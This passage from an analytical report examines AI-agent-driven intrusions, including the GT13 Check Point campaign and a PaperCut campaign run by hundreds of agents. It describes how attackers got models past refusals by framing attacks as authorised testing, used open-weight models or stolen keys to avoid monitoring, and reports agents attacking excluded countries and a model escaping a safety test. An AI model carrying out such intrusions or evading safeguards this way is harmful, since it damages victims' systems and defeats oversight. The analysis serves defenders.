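GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one*, published on 23 November 2026, describes break-ins at 24 of these servers, belonging to 22 organisations. GreyNoise's timeline begins on 2 October, and the confirmed attacks ran from 17 October to 2 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* (2026), GreyNoise watched the attacks through a hijacked file server that the attackers used as a relay, and thinks the campaign is continuing. The victims were in 17 countries. The attackers copied firewall databases and the files that a Check Point system uses to authenticate its own machines. In at least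 one case they unloaded the firewall's rules.

GreyNoise does not know how the attackers first entered the Check Point servers. According to ThreatRoundup, Check Point told BleepingComputer that they used CVE-2026-16232, a flaw that lets an outsider log in as a full administrator. The flaw works only if the server is reachable and its owner has not restricted which computers may connect. Check Point's explanation is plausible because the flaw would give an intruder the kind of access that GreyNoise saw. It also suits Check Point, which had fixed the flaw in July, because it puts the blame on customers who had not installed the fix. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed the flaw as exploited on 22 July, almost three months before the first confirmed attack. The agency did not list the flaw behind the relay until 30 November, a week after GreyNoise's report, according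 to KBY Technologies' *Check Point CVE-2026-16232* (2026).

Other accounts made the campaign look broader. *AI-enabled campaign targets Check Point Security Management servers* (Jones, 2026) reported that the hacker had gained access through flaws in Citrix and Ivanti products. According to Posttoday, ThaiCERT also warned that the attackers were exploiting Citrix and Ivanti devices, and named Windows Server, Microsoft Exchange and VMware among the targets. GreyNoise reports only that the attackers probed such systems. The figure of 99 in ThaiCERT's warning counts the internet addresses that the attackers used, not their victims.

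The evidence that GT13 used an AI agent is thin. GreyNoise says it believes and suspects that AI was used, but it also saw activity that looked like a person typing commands. ThaiCERT presented the suspicion as fact, announcing that GT13 had used "agentic AI" to find flaws and break in, though it added that people had directed the work. ThaiCERT's warning, as Posttoday reported it, doesn't name a model or an agent framework.

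The number of victims is not evidence of autonomy either. Twenty-four servers in 17 days is fewer than two a day, which one person with a working exploit could manage by hand. An agent may well have been involved, but this evidence does not show how much it decided, so GT13 cannot be placed on the autonomy scale.

### Hundreds of agents against PaperCut

The third campaign took place seven weeks before GT13's first confirmed attacks. GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026) attributes it to a probably Russian-speaking attacker who ran hundreds of agents in Codex, using a DeepSeek model in place of OpenAI's own. Schools and companies use PaperCut to track and charge for printing. The software often has broad permissions on its server, which is usually connected to the organisation's central login system.

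PaperCut announced two flaws on 27 August. The attacker started at 14:44 on 31 August (all times are UTC). The attacker's software downloaded the fixed and unfixed versions of PaperCut, compared them and developed exploits from the differences. It also built a small imitation of a company network, with eight invented users, to practise on. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, it broke into a real server in Australia, and by 21:00 it had full control of that victim's Windows network.

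The mass attack began at 08:30 the next morning. The agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September they had entered at least 440 PaperCut systems. These belonged to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify and some that it could not. Almost half the systems were in education, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's natural customers.

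The agents collected passwords or similar secrets on 280 of the 440 systems, but took full control of the Windows network at only 12 organisations, about 3 percent of those identified. (GreyNoise's timeline puts the first of the 12 in Australia, but its table by country lists none there.) The attacker left many victims alone after the first entry, so the 3 percent is not a success rate. Where the agents gained full control, it took them between 5 and 144 minutes.

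GreyNoise can name the framework and the model, and it can list the agents' steps to the second. At 16:04 on the first day, an agent asked the attacker for permission to continue. Five minutes later, the software had built a tool for attacking many targets at once. So a person was present near the start, but the later work looks like several stages run in a row.

The attacker had also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's table lists 20 compromised systems in eight of them. GreyNoise calls this a case of "Agents Gone Wild", though it is uncertain about the cause. Another possible cause is the free database that the attacker's software used to guess the country from each internet address. Such databases make mistakes, and a conventional script using the same one would have made them too.

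| | FortiGate | GT13 | PaperCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned or listed as targets | Management pages across the internet | Citrix, Ivanti and other systems, besides Check Point | 1,005 addresses on an early list |
| Entered | More than 600 devices | 24 servers at 22 organisations | At least 440 systems |
| Taken | Full configurations, with passwords | Firewall databases and identity files | Passwords or similar secrets from 280 systems |
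| Deepest access reported | Central login systems of "multiple organizations" | Firewall rules unloaded in at least one case | Full control of 12 organisations' Windows networks |

### What an ordinary scanner could have done

An ordinary scanner could have carried out the first stage of the FortiGate campaign. Finding a login page and trying a list of common passwords requires no judgement. In 2016 the Mirai program, which contained no language model, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying about sixty factory-set logins. Downloading a configuration file after a successful login is just as easy to automate.

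The same applies to GT13, if Check Point is right about how the attacker got in. ThreatRoundup reports that Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attack programs, includes a module for the flaw. An attacker could have run that module against a list of servers from a search engine without AI.

Even the speed of the PaperCut campaign, which entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds, is not good evidence of what a language model adds. Hundreds of agents working at once could have done this, but so could the mass-attack tool that the software had built the day before. Once an attacker has an exploit and a list of targets, conventional software is usually faster and cheaper than a model that has to consider each server in turn. The agent in Zhuhai, by contrast, stopped after probing about 40 of 25,000 servers.

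The models contributed more before and after the scan than during it. A scanner can't use a flaw until somebody has written code to exploit it, and in the PaperCut case the agents went from the vendor's announcement to a working exploit in an afternoon. Skilled people also compare old and new versions of a program to find what a fix changed, but an attacker without that skill would have had to wait for one of them to publish an exploit. The agents also corrected a fault in their own software during the campaign, where a script would have kept failing until its author noticed.

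Once attackers get in, they find a different network at each victim. In the PaperCut campaign, GreyNoise saw three routes to full control, and the one that worked depended on how the victim had set up its server and whether it had fixed two flaws from 2021. A good script could test for all three in order. A script would have more trouble with the problem the FortiGate attacker gave the second model, which involved a particular company's network where the usual tools had already failed. AWS does not say whether the model's plan worked.

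AWS argues that the FortiGate campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is believable for the custom tools, which AWS says would normally suggest a well-resourced group of developers. It is much less convincing for the 600 break-ins, because the attacker needed little more than a scanner, a list of passwords and firewalls whose owners had left the management page open.

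## What the attackers' tools were made of and what people still did

The FortiGate attacker got in with a scanner and a list of passwords, then relied on two AI services and a large set of custom programs. Most of the other cases also combine ordinary and custom parts. In the table, "unknown" means no published account gives a definite answer.

| Case | Model | Framework | Source of exploits | Parallel agents | Agent's stages | People's part | Confirmed result | Evidence |
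|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Claude Code with custom software | Agent wrote some; free tools | Several, number unknown | Scanning to sorting stolen data | Targets, framework, approval between stages | "A handful" of intrusions | AI company's logs |
| Mexico | Claude; GPT-4.1 for analysis | Claude Code | Known flaws, agent's scripts | Unknown | Most jobs, on request | Targets, orders, corrections | Data theft, extent disputed | Exposed workspace |
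| Brazil | Unknown | Unknown | Flaws in outdated servers | Unknown | Lateral movement, passwords, data theft (inferred) | Unknown | Servers and databases breached | Attack scripts |
| JADEPUFFER | Unknown | Unknown | Known flaws, default passwords | Unknown | Most stages on both machines | Target, servers, perhaps the database password | One database server wrecked | Decoy system |
| Zhuhai operator | DeepSeek | Hermes | Public exploits | Unknown | Choice of product, scanning, failed attempts | First order, all successful attacks | Agent: none. By hand: data from 3 organisations, commands run on 11 servers | Exposed workspace |
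| Thailand | Unknown | Hermes | Public exploits, custom scripts | Unknown | Privilege checks, file searches | Some orders, rest unknown | Commands run on ministry machines | Exposed workspace |
| Taiwan | Unknown | Hermes and OpenClaw, adapted | None needed: weak passwords, open interfaces | Up to 8 | Scanning to data theft | Target, building and tuning, some manual work | 85 accounts, 2,564 records | Exposed workspace, ministry statement |
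| FortiGate | At least two commercial models | Custom programs, CyberStrikeAI | Weak passwords | Unknown | Unknown; models planned and wrote tools | Probably most of each intrusion | More than 600 devices | Exposed workspace |
| GT13 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably one known flaw | Unknown | Unknown; AI only suspected | Apparently typed some commands | 24 servers | Hijacked relay server |
| PaperCut | DeepSeek | Codex | Agents wrote them from the vendor's fix | Hundreds | Exploit to full control | Aim, excluded countries, an early approval | At least 440 systems | Timed record of agents' steps |

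Nobody has publicly identified the model in half of these cases, and only two accounts give the number of agents running in parallel. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck told TechRadar that readers of any such disclosure should ask "which model ran the operation". If the model is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the attacker succeeded because the model was strong or the target was weak, and no AI company can look for the attack in its records.

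### Parts that anyone can get

The frameworks investigators identified were mostly products for programmers or ordinary users. The exception was CyberStrikeAI, which the FortiGate attacker had installed. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw, describes that framework as connecting a model to memory, tools, scheduling and messaging channels, and an intruder needs much the same things. The study also warns that an agent's small mistakes can turn into irreversible actions on a system, as happened when the Zhuhai operator's agent shared the wrong folder with the whole internet.

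Attackers can choose the framework and the model separately. The PaperCut attacker ran a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex. Cyber Security News (2026) describes a June 2026 campaign seeking intelligence on Taiwan that used DeepSeek to reason about attacks and write scripts. The agent took its instructions from CLAUDE.md, the filename that Anthropic's Claude Code uses for standing instructions. This suggests the attackers used Claude Code or a framework that reads the same files, but it does not show that they used a Claude model.

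According to Trend Micro, the attackers in Mexico and Brazil first put a small relay program on a compromised server, and the agent sent its commands through it into the internal network. The agent therefore did not need to run on the victims' machines. Some of the scripts in the Thai case also used a relay, though Hunt.io could not confirm that it led into the ministry. A relay lets an attacker use a framework without modifying it, and the victim sees the commands but has no copy of the agent to examine.

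The attackers mostly used flaws that were already public, or needed no software flaw at all. Apostol's *The Rise of Autonomous Cyber Operations* describes even the 2025 espionage campaign as exploiting known vulnerabilities with open-source tools, although in Anthropic's own example Claude found a flaw in a victim's system and wrote the exploit. Trend Micro is right that agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations", but the PaperCut case showed that they do not always need somebody else's exploit.

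Commercial search services saved the attackers much of the scanning. The Mexican operator gave Claude access to Shodan, a search engine for devices reachable from the internet, and VulDB, a catalogue of software flaws. The operators in Zhuhai and Thailand had keys for FOFA, and the one in Zhuhai had also installed a free add-on that turns plain-language requests into FOFA searches. These services could presumably see what their customers looked up, but none of the reports mentions a service noticing an attacker.

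Stored notes and procedures let an agent continue where it left off. Unit 42 found three saved attack procedures in the Zhuhai operator's copy of Hermes. One came with the framework, and the operator made the other two, one of which told DeepSeek how to use the operator's own search program. Unit 42 concludes that the whole setup was designed to save and reuse successful procedures. The recovered session contains no successful attack for the agent to learn from, so this conclusion describes only what the software can do. The Mexican operator's notes are better evidence of an agent using its memory, because they let Claude resume unfinished jobs at each victim.

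Sending the agent instructions through a chat channel seems to be less common. The Zhuhai operator used Telegram, as an ordinary Hermes user might, and so could direct the agent from a phone. The agent in the Thai case had a web panel, and the Mexican operator gave instructions through a command-line tool.

### What the attackers had to build

Almost every attacker also had custom software, but most of it did ordinary jobs. The Mexican operator had a back door that could move files and relay traffic, and the Brazilian group had its own two relay programs. Hades, the implant in the Thai case, and ENCFORGE, the ransomware in the JADEPUFFER case, are more polished, but intruders have used both kinds of program for decades. These programs would have been just as useful to a person working without an agent.

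Software for coordinating agents, like the frameworks of the espionage group and the Taiwan operator, is less common.

Models probably wrote much of the custom code, but researchers disagree about how to recognise their work. Trend Micro lists "perfect error handling" as a sign that a model helped to write the Mexican back door. AWS, by contrast, says the FortiGate attacker's tools failed on unusual input, which it considers typical of unrefined AI code. Both companies also point to unnecessary or overly detailed comments, which are a better clue than the quality of the program. Even good evidence that a model wrote a tool is little help in determining whether a person or an agent ran it.

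### What people still did

In every case with good evidence about the operator, a person decided whom to attack or what kind of target to look for. Even the agent in Zhuhai, which had the most freedom, followed an operator's instruction. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that people appeared to have chosen the first targets and objectives in Taiwan too.

People also rented servers, opened accounts, connected the tools and got the models to cooperate, usually by presenting the attack as authorised testing. Readers can easily miss this work when an account begins with the agent's first command. In the JADEPUFFER case, people's work may have included the most valuable step, getting the database password.

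Trey Ford, chief strategy and trust officer at the security company Bugcrowd, argued in the same SecureWorld article that an agent cannot identify which systems matter to a victim's business. Claude's discovery of the industrial server at the Monterrey water utility is a counterexample. Ford may still be right about an organisation's less obvious priorities. An agent can recognise a type of machine from its documentation, but it may not detect that the company's largest contract depends on a spreadsheet on an old laptop.

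People also made use of the stolen data and access. The Mexican operator used the tax authority's data to forge certificates, and the espionage group apparently passed its access to other teams. Agents have drafted ransom notes, but none of these accounts describes an agent collecting a ransom or selling stolen data.

### How much skill it takes

Several security companies say agents have largely removed the need for skill. Clark writes that "tradecraft that once implied a capable human now implies a capable model". Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, told SecureWorld that attackers no longer need highly skilled operators.

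By contrast, Dream's post on the Taiwan attack, quoted by CyberScoop, says that a system that works at this level "demands careful adjustment to the specific task" and work on how the agents coordinate and make decisions. But Dream's strategy chief, Amir Becker, told Lagonsin that such an operation once needed a sophisticated team and months of work, while this one "ran for four days" with publicly available components.

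Becker is comparing different things, because the months include preparation and the four days cover only the recorded attacks. Nobody has published how long the operator spent building and tuning the framework, or how many earlier versions failed. Public components also prove little about the skill needed, because most parts of a good conventional hacking operation are public too.

The Mexican breach is the best evidence that agents reduce the need for skill. Its operator needed Claude to explain unfamiliar systems and still took large amounts of government data. AWS compares the FortiGate operation to an assembly line "helping less skilled workers produce at scale", but that attacker got stuck whenever the model's plan did not fit the situation.

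The operator in Zhuhai is a poor example for Tenable's claim that the barrier to entry is collapsing. Tenable argues that one person had built tools comparable to those used against Taiwan, but this person was a self-described security researcher who wrote custom scanners, not a beginner. It is also unclear whether the tools were comparable, because only the Taiwan framework is known to have checked its findings systematically.

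An attacker with little skill can therefore now do serious harm to poorly protected systems, but often cannot choose which ones. To get through several stages of an intrusion at a chosen target, attackers needed either a person who kept directing the agent, as in Mexico, or a carefully built system, as in Taiwan. Dream's remark seems right about the Taiwan case.

This may not remain true for long. A framework is software, so once one group has tuned it, others can copy or buy it. Haber expects criminals to sell these techniques as they now sell ransomware. A stronger model may also need less tuning. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the espionage group's way of working had already spread to lone individuals.

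The published cases may also make attackers look less skilled than they are. Six of the ten cases in the table were discovered wholly or partly because somebody left files where outsiders could read them. A careful group with a good framework would be much less likely to appear in the table.

### Why attackers chose the models they did

A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers. The supplier can train it to refuse harmful requests, scan prompts for signs of an attack, keep records and close accounts. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware avoid this monitoring and can retrain the model not to refuse.

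The Zhuhai operator's agent ran on DeepSeek's own hosted service, although the case is often cited as an example of the move to open-weight models. DeepSeek could have refused the requests or banned the account, as OpenAI did, but Unit 42 does not report that DeepSeek did either. The operator had found a more permissive supplier but still depended on its servers.

Unit 42 thinks safeguards at American companies helped push the operator toward DeepSeek, and writes that attackers "follow the path of least resistance". Price, language or convenience could explain the choice equally well. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in mainland China, so the operator would have needed an intermediary to use Codex or Claude Code even for harmless work. Unit 42 also found settings for four other Chinese model families, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and takes them as a sign that the operator was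 comparing the available models.

Other attackers, including the 2025 espionage group and the later group linked to Russian espionage, accepted the risk of relying on an American supplier. Stolen accounts can reduce that risk. Clark warns of "LLMjacking", in which an attacker uses someone else's access key to run a model at the owner's expense. The JADEPUFFER agent searched for such keys, though it is not known to have used any. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the requests appear to come from an established customer, and a ban first affects the victim of the theft, though the supplier can still refuse the requests.

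### Whether safeguards stop attackers or move them elsewhere

Safeguards have clearly delayed some attacks, but at the Mexican tax authority, Claude's refusals delayed the operator by only about 40 minutes. The later bans may not have ended the activity, since Unit 42 linked further intrusions to it and found a chat program on the attackers' servers that works with several AI suppliers.

That looks like displacement, but the evidence is weak. The chat program may have been there before the bans, and the link to the original operator is uncertain. The Zhuhai case is no better as a test, since the operator's DeepSeek agent, used after OpenAI disabled an account, failed because of how the targets were set up. Measuring the effect of a ban would require following the same attackers afterwards, and no AI company has published such a study. Anthropic's count of 832 accounts banned in a year does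 not show how many people came back under another name.

The wider trend suggests that safeguards have not kept AI out of intrusions. Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation-State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) found that states used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. The increase may partly reflect better detection, and it measures stages rather than successful attacks. But Anthropic's September report describes the same spread, even though the company was banning attackers throughout the period.

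Moving an attacker to another model can still help if that model is worse, but it also makes the attacker harder for defenders to track. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign in its own records and warned some of the victims, which it could not have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI could likewise use its records to match the Zhuhai operator to an account. Strict refusals with no monitoring would give up much of this benefit, because attackers would leave without anyone learning what they had been doing.

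Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor or ban people who download the models, so they have to act before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent.

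Users can't restore knowledge removed from a model by switching something off, as they can with trained refusals. But much of an intrusion consists of reading error messages, writing short programs and understanding how servers work, and a model needs those skills for legitimate programming too. An agent can also look up what its model doesn't know, as the Taiwan framework did in its research sessions. Moonshot's measure may therefore slow attackers less if they connect the model to the internet. Moonshot also can't take the model back, since it made the weights public on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

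### The rival claims to be first

At least four cases come with a claim to be the first of their kind, or among the first.

| Published | Claim | An earlier case that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Anthropic | First reported "AI-orchestrated" espionage campaign | None among these cases |
| May 2026, Trend Micro | "Among the first" it observed in which agents ran attacks from entry to data theft | The 2025 espionage campaign |
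| July 2026, Clark | First documented "agentic ransomware" | The 2025 extortion campaign with Claude Code |
| August 2026, Dream and the press | First fully autonomous attack on a government | The breaches in Mexico and Thailand |

Anthropic's claim is the easiest to defend because it covers only reported cases of espionage, and no earlier report has surfaced. But "orchestrated" overstates how much Claude did between approvals. Trend Micro's wording does not rule out other cases, though its evidence from Mexico supports a smaller role for the agent than that wording suggests.

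Whether Clark's claim holds depends on the words "ransomware" and "end-to-end". The criminal in the 2025 extortion campaign threatened to publish data but did not encrypt it, so that campaign does not clearly count as an earlier ransomware case. The unexplained password is a reason to drop "end-to-end", but it is still reasonable to claim that this was the first documented case of an agent carrying out the encryption.

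The claims about Taiwan became stronger as they were repeated. Dream described "a first-of-its-kind breach", according to the Taipei Times (2026). CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* called the breach the first known "fully autonomous attack on government agencies", then quoted Taiwan's statement that hackers had used a hybrid approach.

The Mexican and Thai cases were already public, so Ford was right to object that the Taiwan case was not the first AI-driven attack on a government, but wrong to call it "the first one we've heard about".

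These claims also depend on which intrusions have been disclosed. The Thai intrusion probably began before the Taiwan attacks, and others may have begun even earlier without anyone finding the attacker's server.

### Additive or transformative?

Tenable concludes that attacks with agents are "additive, not transformative". It says that using agents to carry out the work is new, but that attackers still use ordinary methods to get in, ordinary servers to control compromised machines and ordinary ways to hide. Hogue-Spears similarly said the Taiwan attack had "invented nothing new".

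The table mostly supports this. Known flaws, weak passwords and exposed interfaces account for nearly all the confirmed entries, and a defender who had closed those openings would have stopped most of the attackers, whether or not they used agents. The PaperCut case fits less well, because agents that turn a patch into an exploit within hours leave defenders less time to install the patch.

The "not transformative" judgement is about methods, which can stay the same while their use changes a great deal. Tenable itself argues that agents have changed the speed of attacks and how many an attacker can run at once, and that the barrier to entry has collapsed. If all of that is true, the judgement applies to the individual steps of an attack and is little guide to the overall danger.

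Tenable's comparison of the attackers is less convincing than its general conclusion. Tenable found "strikingly similar capability levels" in the Taiwan operator, the Zhuhai operator and JADEPUFFER, and attributed this to their use of the same free tools, naming Hermes, OpenClaw and DeepSeek. But Hermes is known to have been used in only two of the three cases, and OpenClaw and DeepSeek in one each. Nobody has publicly identified JADEPUFFER's framework or model. The results also varied widely, from access to a government's personnel records in Taiwan to no successful break-in by the agent in Zhuhai.

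Tenable also contrasts these attacks with "living off the land", in which intruders use programs already present on the victim's machines, and estimates that most of the activity was "AI-agent-driven" instead. But an agent can use the victim's own programs as easily as a person can, and Unit 42 found that the attackers in the later Mexican campaign, who also used AI, relied on such programs. A defender who took Tenable's contrast literally might stop watching for misuse of these programs, which is routine for agents.

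At least one of the seven incidents that Tenable groups together was a model escaping from a safety test, not an attack. Tenable includes it because it says AI systems acted beyond their operators' intentions in all seven. That description is wrong for the Taiwan and JADEPUFFER cases, where the agents broadly did what their operators wanted. The difference matters for defence because better containment at an AI laboratory would not have protected Taiwan's employee portal.

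Tenable predicted in August that the same or similar frameworks would probably be used against targets outside Taiwan within three to six months, but acknowledged that the Zhuhai case made this prediction look conservative. Hermes had already been running commands inside Thailand's finance ministry in July.

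## How much the agents changed the speed and scale of attacks

*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes AI as highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely to change their goals. Reports often don't distinguish the speed of a single step from the speed of the whole intrusion, or the number of targets attacked from the number breached. An agent can repair a failed command in half a minute, but this doesn't shorten the intrusion much if a person then takes a day to approve the next stage. Similarly, an operator can attack ten times as many targets without breaking into any more of them.

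| Quantity | Cases that bear on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | JADEPUFFER's 31-second repair; eight versions of a script in seven minutes in Mexico | Most of the steps where an agent got stuck |
| Time for a whole intrusion | PaperCut, 5 to 144 minutes from entry to full control; Taiwan, four days of recorded attacks | Preparation time |
| Targets per operator | About 30 in the 2025 espionage campaign; more than 460 for the Zhuhai operator, some of them by hand | The number of people in most groups |
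| Successful intrusions | "A handful" in the espionage campaign; none by the Zhuhai agent; at least 440 PaperCut systems | What the same attackers would have achieved without agents |

None of the cases includes a similar attacker working on the same targets without an agent for comparison. The closest substitute is data on ordinary attacks, which security companies have timed for years.

### How fast attackers already were

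*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The report is a reasonable baseline because nearly all the cases with agents came later. Mandiant saw attackers using AI in 2025, but did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

Some of these attackers were already very fast. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which then steals data or encrypts files. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This drop is not good evidence of AI use, because it happened when the first group started installing the second group's malware during the initial infection, which left almost nothing to hand over.

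Another common measure is breakout time, how long intruders take to get from the first compromised machine to another. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 at 48 minutes and the fastest at 51 seconds. The PaperCut agents took 5 to 144 minutes to gain full control of a victim's Windows network. Full control normally comes well after the first move to another machine, so the agents were probably faster than a typical criminal in 2024. But the two ranges overlap a good deal, and the agents' times come from only 12 victims, which may have been the easiest targets.

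India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has made a stronger claim about whole intrusions, writing that agents cut the time between the first entry and the final damage "from days to a few hours" in a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) quotes this from one CERT-In advisory and describes a later one, from November 2026. In the November advisory, CERT-In said that attackers using AI had altered business records and approvals at financial firms and technology suppliers, after which legitimate payment systems sent out the money. Separately, it had found attackers using agents against companies, universities and government bodies. The agents scanned for openings, studied patches to produce exploits, and changed their methods when blocked.

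CERT-In sells no security products, so its claim deserves more weight than a similar one from a vendor. But the claim is hard to use, because the quoted passages contain no timeline for any victim and no source for the "days" that such attacks used to take. If "a few hours" means four, the attacks became 12 times faster if "days" means two days, and 42 times faster if it means a week. CERT-In also wrote that groups of agents worked in parallel "for hours to days", so some of these operations took much longer than a few hours.

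Attackers can also save time before an intrusion, between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use. Mandiant estimates that attackers exploited flaws a mean of seven days before the maker released a patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can produce such a mean even if most exploitation starts after the patch. The *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gives a median of just a few hours from disclosure to a working exploit, though attacks may come later.

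In the PaperCut case, the agents reached their first real victim less than four hours after they started, but the attacker did not start them until four days after PaperCut had announced the flaws. Anyone who installed the fix within three days was safe from them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to the Taiwanese ministry's report. That will be far too long if the next attacker starts the agents on the day of the announcement.

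### What 80 to 90 percent would mean for one operator

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign. If that figure is right and "work" means the operator's time, one operator could do at most five to ten times as much as without Claude.

Suppose that an intrusion takes an operator 100 hours by hand. If an agent does 80 percent of the work and needs no attention while it runs, the operator still has 20 hours of work and can complete five intrusions in the time that one used to take. If the agent does 90 percent, the operator has 10 hours left and can complete ten. If *f* is the agent's share and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − *f*). A faster agent does not raise this limit, because the operator still has to do the remaining work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl,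 who in 1967 made a similar argument about computers with several processors.

The real gain is smaller if the agent fails more often than a person would, or if each target needs extra preparation and checking. If *r* is the agent's success rate divided by the person's, and *s* is the extra work per target as a share of the original 100 hours, the number of successful intrusions per operator is multiplied by *r* / (1 − *f* + *s*).

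| Assumptions | Agent does 80% | Agent does 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds as often as a person, no extra work | 5 times | 10 times |
| Succeeds half as often | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Needs 10 extra hours per target | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| Succeeds half as often and needs 10 extra hours | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Succeeds a fifth as often and needs 10 extra hours | 0.7 times | No change |

The espionage operators had to spend extra time checking Claude's results, but the ten-hour figure is invented. In the last row, an operator would have done as well or better without the agent.

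Building the agent framework also takes time, but this matters less when there are more targets. For example, if an intrusion takes 100 hours by hand, the framework takes 500 hours to build, and the agent then does 90 percent of the work, an operator with five targets spends 110 hours on each, which is more than by hand. The average falls to 20 hours with 50 targets and to 11 with 500, close to the minimum of 10. A group that can copy somebody else's framework needs far fewer targets to get close to that minimum.

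The limit of five to ten times does not apply to every campaign, because it assumes that each new target adds the same amount of human work. That was roughly true when the espionage operators approved each stage. The PaperCut attacker, however, seems to have set the aim and the excluded countries once for the entire campaign. If a person does the same amount of work for one target as for a thousand, the limit does not apply, although ordinary scanning software has had this advantage for decades.

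The limit also rises quickly as the agent's share approaches 100 percent, from 20 times at 95 percent to 100 times at 99 percent. So a modest improvement that removes most of the remaining approvals could matter more than everything the agent has taken over so far.

"Five times as many" also means little for someone like the Mexican operator, who could not have carried out the intrusion without an agent and whose starting number is therefore close to zero. Agents may add more attacks by bringing in new attackers than by making experienced ones more productive.

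### Whether there are more successful attacks

The NCSC's public statements changed during the autumn of 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

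These statements are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays level if people who used to work by hand have switched to agents. A rise that began in September may also have taken until November to become clear. The third statement is the best official evidence that agents are now common in real attacks, because organisations in several sectors had reported incidents to the NCSC. But Martin's article gives no count, so "marked" could mean dozens of attacks or thousands.

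Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs publishes monthly counts that separate attempts from successes. Government agencies supplied 73,093 items of threat intelligence in March 2026 and 90,114 in June. The share involving information gathering, mainly scanning and probing, rose from 49 to 55 percent, while the share involving actual intrusions fell from 11 to 9 percent. If those percentages hold for all the items, information gathering rose by about 38 percent in three months and intrusions stayed at roughly 8,000. We would expect this pattern if attackers could scan with less effort but had not become better at breaking in. However, these figures cover only two months, and the ministry does not attribute the increase to AI.

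The number of incidents that the agencies themselves reported also rose slowly. They reported 187 in June, 12 percent more than a year earlier, and 104 of those came from security exercises.

British figures are less useful. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the 12 months to May 2026, about three-quarters of them linked to hostile states. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives a similar number for a much shorter period. The first works out to about 17 a month and the second to 40, so neither can reliably be used to measure a trend.

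IBM's survey of data breaches uses the term "AI-enabled" for much more than attacks by agents. The survey covered 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and one in four of the malicious breaches were AI-enabled, according to Insurance Portal's *artificial intelligence models and applications a growing target for attackers*. That was 56 percent more than in the previous survey, which implies an earlier share of about 16 percent. Nearly half of the AI-enabled attacks used deepfakes to impersonate somebody, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, and the next most common technique was malware written with AI. A criminal can clone a manager's voice to get a payment approved, for example, without using an agent in the victim's network.

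### Which attacks become public

Careless operators are overrepresented in the published cases, which probably makes attackers with agents look less capable than they are. Security firms' choice of what to publish has the opposite effect, because they write about striking cases and failures rarely are. Suppose that agents succeed in 10 of every 100 attempts, and that firms publish half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures. Readers would see five successes and four or five failures, and would conclude that agents succeed about half the time instead of one time in ten. Unit 42's account of the agent in Zhuhai is valuable partly because it describes a failure in detail. Andy Piazza's remark that most of the AI attacks his team sees do not succeed is also a rare hint about the cases that firms leave out.

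Investigators also have to recognise an agent before they can report one. They often identify agents by explanatory comments in the code, which a careful operator could remove. The intrusion would then look like human work and might be counted in the baseline for human attackers.

The baselines also have gaps, because Mandiant's figures cover only organisations that noticed an intrusion and called in Mandiant. They omit the longest intrusions, which no one has noticed yet. These gaps are hard to correct because nobody knows how many attacks went unseen. The published cases are good evidence that agents can do certain things in real networks, but they are a very poor guide to how often the agents succeed.

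### What models can do in controlled tests

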